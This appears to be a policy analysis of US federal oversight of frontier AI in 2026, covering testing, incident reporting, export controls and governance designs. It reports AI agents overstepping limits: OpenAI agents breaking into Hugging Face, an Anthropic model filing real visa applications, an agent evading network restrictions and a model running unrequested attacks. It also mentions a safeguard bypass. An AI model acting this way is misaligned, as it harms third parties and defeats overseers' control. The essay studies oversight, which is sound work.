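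The draft Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre only from 2027 to 2029, mainly to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to provide the money each year. A president could not have abolished the centre alone, but could have appointed a director who took little interest in frontier risks.

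Congress could make neglect harder by listing the dangers CAISI must test for, including loss of control, and requiring it to publish results by fixed dates. But presidents can also hold back money. In August 2025 Trump withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money was due to expire before Congress had to act. CAISI's whole budget would be much smaller, so a similar cut would probably attract less attention.

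**A new licensing agency** is the design that would give experts the most power over dangerous models and do the most damage if a president misused it. A president could order the agency to approve a friendly company's model or delay a critic's. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, a Trump appointee, suggested that television stations could face action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended his show for several days. Clear standards and quick court review would reduce the risk of similar pressure on AI companies, but a long delay could hurt a developer even if it eventually won in court.

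**An AI accident board.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't make rules or fine anyone. Its findings about a crash's cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which helps investigators concentrate on prevention. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long proposed a similar board for algorithms. Such a board could have investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without relying on OpenAI to choose the investigators.

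Because the board would only investigate and advise, it might qualify for the protection that *Slaughter* denied the FTC. That is far from certain, particularly if the board could force companies to hand over records. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the transportation board's vice chairman, without explanation.

The government has already tried something similar for cyberattacks. In 2022 the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board blamed a major Chinese hack on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, so its industry members did not stop it from criticising a powerful company. But in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute requiring it to continue and the power to force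 companies to provide evidence, both of which this board lacked.

**Independent verification organisations.** A president can't fire a private auditor, but under the FRONTIER Act he could control the official who licenses auditors. The greater danger is from industry, because developers would hire and pay the auditors judging their safeguards. The under secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes that an auditor could lose its licence if it lost its independence.

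Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports much more accurate, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

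AI safety is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would work less well. But Congress could copy the payment system. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the Commerce Department would assign each one a qualified verifier at random. Random assignment would offer less protection than in Gujarat, because there would be only a few verifiers and a few very large developers. But a developer could no longer dismiss a verifier for being too strict.

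Verifiers also need access to what they are judging. The draft Great American AI Act would have given auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A government office should check a sample of the verifiers' work, as Boeing's delegated certification shows.

**A technology office in Congress.** From 1972 to 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a president could not dismiss its staff. *Slaughter* doesn't threaten this design, because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. But Republicans stopped funding the office after winning both chambers in 1994. The law that created it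 is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again.

A revived office could explain technical evidence to legislators who would otherwise rely on lobbyists. But it could not enforce safety rules, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not put an official it can remove in charge of carrying out laws.

Many congressional committees share responsibility for AI. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight committees in the House alone, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a special joint committee on AI to bring the work together, according to WFTV. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted more details, while Ted Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no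 sense".

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946 to 1977) is a warning. It had members from both chambers, could propose laws and had a legal right to information about secret nuclear work. Its members became experts, but critics accused them of promoting nuclear power and paying too little attention to safety. A single AI committee would similarly give companies fewer legislators to win over. Rotating its members would reduce the risk of industry influence but give them less time to learn the subject.

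Congress could combine several designs. CAISI could test models, an accident board could investigate failures and an office in Congress could check what both reported. To hide a serious problem, a president or company would then have to influence several bodies with different leaders. This protection would work only if each body received the evidence directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get only a yearly summary of incidents that leaves out company names. Sending the full reports to a secure office in Congress would cost little and would not require limiting the president's power to dismiss officials.

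## How well could the government handle dangerous frontier models in 2026?

The federal government could do little about dangerous frontier models in 2026 without help from the companies that built them. Officials tested models that developers chose to share, and they relied on companies to disclose serious incidents. No law was designed to let them halt a dangerous model, although in June they used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Conflict between the parties explains only a small part of this, because Congress had left the same gaps under both parties and several of the worst fights of 2026 were among Trump's own officials.

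### Testing models before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers could measure everything a model could do. But the work depended on voluntary agreements. CAISI could not demand a model, and developers did not have to fix the problems it found.

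Trump created a second route through an executive order on June 2. He had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the event after inviting AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

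The process has three steps, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other partners.
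3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar tools.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval. The order also defines a covered model by its hacking abilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had mediocre hacking abilities would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

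Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which companies take part or what happens after a bad result.

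CAISI also stopped publishing its findings. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the centre's power.

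The UK AI Security Institute cannot block a model either, but its findings are much easier to see. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The cards listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI's testers were worse, because they may have reported problems privately.

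The British institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results became public on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

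CAISI had the expertise to test models, but officials in its own administration stopped it from publishing what it found. Party conflict therefore doesn't explain well why Britain's tests were more visible than those in the US. Legislation can't explain the difference either, because neither country has a law requiring developers to submit models for testing.

### Finding out about incidents

The most serious known incident of 2026 began on July 11, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), press coverage of the incident and, for July 21 and 22, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*:

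- **July 11 to 13:** the agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its role.
- **July 22:** Representative Jay Obernolte cited the incident at a House hearing as a reason to give CAISI more money.
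- **August 26:** OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on what had happened.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other.

No federal law specifically required OpenAI to report that its agents had attacked another company. Biden's revoked order had no deadline for reporting accidents, so under it the break-in might at most have appeared later in a developer's test results. California's law did not apply because it has an exception for evaluations.

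A stricter law might not have produced a faster announcement. OpenAI went public about a day after it identified its agents, well within the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act would allow. The longer delay was the week between the end of the attack and that discovery. A reporting deadline can't shorten that delay, but a duty to monitor agents closely might.

The public waited longer to hear about two incidents at Anthropic, but only about five days to hear about a later one at OpenAI.

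| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | July 30 |
| An Anthropic model filed visa applications | May and August | October |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 21 |
| An OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training | September 20 | By September 25 |

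In the visa case, when a practice version of a government form failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

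The earlier Anthropic noticed the problem in each case, the more a reporting deadline would have helped. If the company knew for weeks, the government would have found out much sooner under a legal duty to report.

The administration responded in October. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm quickly. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, to design a process for reporting incidents.

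The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers, including notifying the government. It covers incidents during both training and evaluation, so it fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's law does.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes an agent that a hacker has tricked with hidden instructions. The distinction is useful for researchers studying whether models stay under control, but it may be less useful in the first hours of an attack, when investigators don't yet know who or what gave the instructions.

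The demand uses the word "must," but no law backs it, so a developer that stayed silent would not be breaking a federal reporting law. Companies still have reasons to comply, since the government buys their products and showed in June that it could disrupt their sales.

Party conflict did not cause this gap. Members of both parties had proposed bills to make reports compulsory, but Congress had not passed any of them. A lack of expertise explains part of the delay in July, but OpenAI, which has some of the world's best AI researchers, took a week to identify its own agents.

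### Stopping a dangerous model

The government forced a halt only once, in June. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and the government responded with an export ban. Anthropic called the bypass methods "simple" and said that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

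Export controls normally keep goods and technology from leaving the country, but they can also restrict what foreigners inside it may use. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

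In late June Commerce let around 100 organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The controls were the first major use of export controls against AI models themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

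The executive branch could stop a model quickly, but its process for deciding when to do so was poor. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, yet Transformer reports that the results had little influence. The treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, David Sacks and several business leaders competed to shape the decision. Export control law largely exempts such decisions from the usual court review, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer could challenge a final order.

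Export controls also work poorly for models that a company hasn't released. In July, a ban on foreign users might have denied some OpenAI employees access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but American employees could have kept running them.

The White House sometimes made requests instead. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI delayed the wider release but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

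### The companies' own pauses

Apart from the export ban, the main halts of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

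OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around network restrictions during training. This time it stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the decision to separate incidents over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

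These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are evidence that developers sometimes act on safety concerns without a legal order. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. No outside body had to agree that OpenAI's new safeguards were good enough before it resumed its largest training run. The September 20 incident came just over three weeks after that, though this doesn't prove OpenAI restarted too early.

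A developer that pauses alone also risks falling behind competitors that don't. A government order could reduce that risk by applying to every American developer, though it would not bind Chinese companies.

### The accord, the task force and the FTC inquiry

Three other federal measures that became public in the autumn either left companies mostly to supervise themselves or relied on powers officials already had.

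The first was the White House accord of September 29. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It gives nobody the power to stop a model. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using those evaluators.

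In November the administration still had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An early December report on WPXI noted that the accord leaves room for future regulation, but Congress had not agreed on what those rules should be.

The Super Intelligence Force came next. On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). That doesn't disqualify him as a coordinator, but he needs technical advice from people he trusts.

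Clayton has emphasised the danger of falling behind China and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". If he believes a pause is itself dangerous, he may want strong evidence before recommending one.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the role government should play, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. It will also look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its main results by early December were the demand for disclosure and the plan for a reporting process.

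The Justice Department announced a related task force on November 5. It will coordinate AI cases and write guidance on prosecuting them, but its founding memo concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Criminal law is poorly suited to incidents like the Hugging Face attack because prosecutors in hacking cases usually have to show that someone intended to break in, which is difficult if nobody told the agents to do it.

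The third measure was a Federal Trade Commission investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which an official at the commission confirmed on September 30, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand documents and sue companies for deceiving customers, for example by advertising safeguards they don't use. But it cannot approve models before release, and its investigations are normally confidential until it brings or settles a case, so outsiders can't easily judge its progress.

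The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, which could help the two bodies share information. But the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and the president can dismiss Ferguson since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. The inquiry is therefore unlikely to continue if Trump wants it to end.

### Keeping people who can judge a model

CAISI had some excellent scientists but little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. A federal loan brought the total to about $15 million. Transformer estimates that the British institute had almost six times that and more than three times the staff. AP counts only the $10 million and puts the British budget at about eight times that.

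If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on salaries of $200,000, roughly the cap for most federal workers, it could pay 50 people and would have nothing left for computing, offices or secure equipment.

The centre also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well as NIST itself.

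These problems had little to do with disagreement between the parties. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte, who thinks it needs closer to $100 million, proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, also told the committee that the centre could use more resources.

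The proposal for a larger amount did not become law, even though leading members of both parties liked it. Obernolte said it failed because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead pointed to a House rule that kept the committee from exceeding $20 million.

CAISI also got another name in the autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence". More importantly, officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to AP. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention.

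Both views have some support. When CAISI was further from the White House in June, its tests barely affected the decision on Mythos and Fable. But White House officials also stopped it from publishing. The British institute has a better balance, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and the institute still publishes its results.

### What caused the gaps?

One explanation is that Trump reversed Biden's policy. Another is that Congress never passed a law, under either party. A third is that AI improved too fast for any government to keep up. The table compares these explanations by describing what would have happened if someone had fixed each problem.

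| Task | If Trump had kept Biden's order | If Congress had passed a strong law | If tests and monitoring had been better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Developers would have had to share their own test results | The government could have demanded access | Testers could have found more dangers |
| Learn of incidents | Little change | Developers would have had to report what they knew | Developers could have noticed sooner |
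| Stop a model | Little change | Officials would have had a clear power and limits on using it | Officials would have had better evidence |
| Keep expert staff | Little change in CAISI's budget | CAISI could have had secure funding | A shortage of experts would probably have remained |

The reversal explains the least, because Biden's order gave the government no power to stop a model's release, and CAISI's $10 million budget was no larger in his last year. Britain's institute kept growing after the governing party changed in July 2024, so a change of power doesn't have to weaken a testing body. But the reversal did end the US government's right to see developers' test results.

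The lack of a law explains more, because a statute could have required access, reports and a fair process for halting a model. Congress passed no such law in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, or in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers. But the British institute did useful work without one, and a law would not have made OpenAI notice its agents any sooner.

That delay fits the third explanation. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told AP that older tests might check whether an agent had booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake along the way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May, attended by more than 400 people, warned that ordinary security tools may not detect an agent's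 unauthorised actions. They also warned that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent with access to many services. NIST published the workshop's findings in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack.

None of the three explains why the administration removed CAISI's director, ignored its tests and stopped its reports. Those decisions came from rivalry and distrust inside one administration, and better technology would not have prevented them. A law could have made some of them harder, for example by requiring CAISI to publish its results.

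Companies' internal records would show when they first noticed each incident, which could help establish how much each cause mattered. If they knew for weeks before telling anyone, the lack of a reporting law did more harm, but if they told the government as soon as they knew, better monitoring should come first.

CAISI's unpublished assessments would also help show whether its scientists warned officials about dangers that later appeared. If they did, the main problem was that nobody was required to act on the warnings. If their tests missed those dangers, giving CAISI more authority would have helped less. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can demand the assessments, though the administration may refuse to hand over classified material.

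New York's frontier AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, will be another test. If the state learns of incidents that the federal government doesn't, that will be good evidence that a legal duty to report them works. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong or that developers didn't notice when something did.
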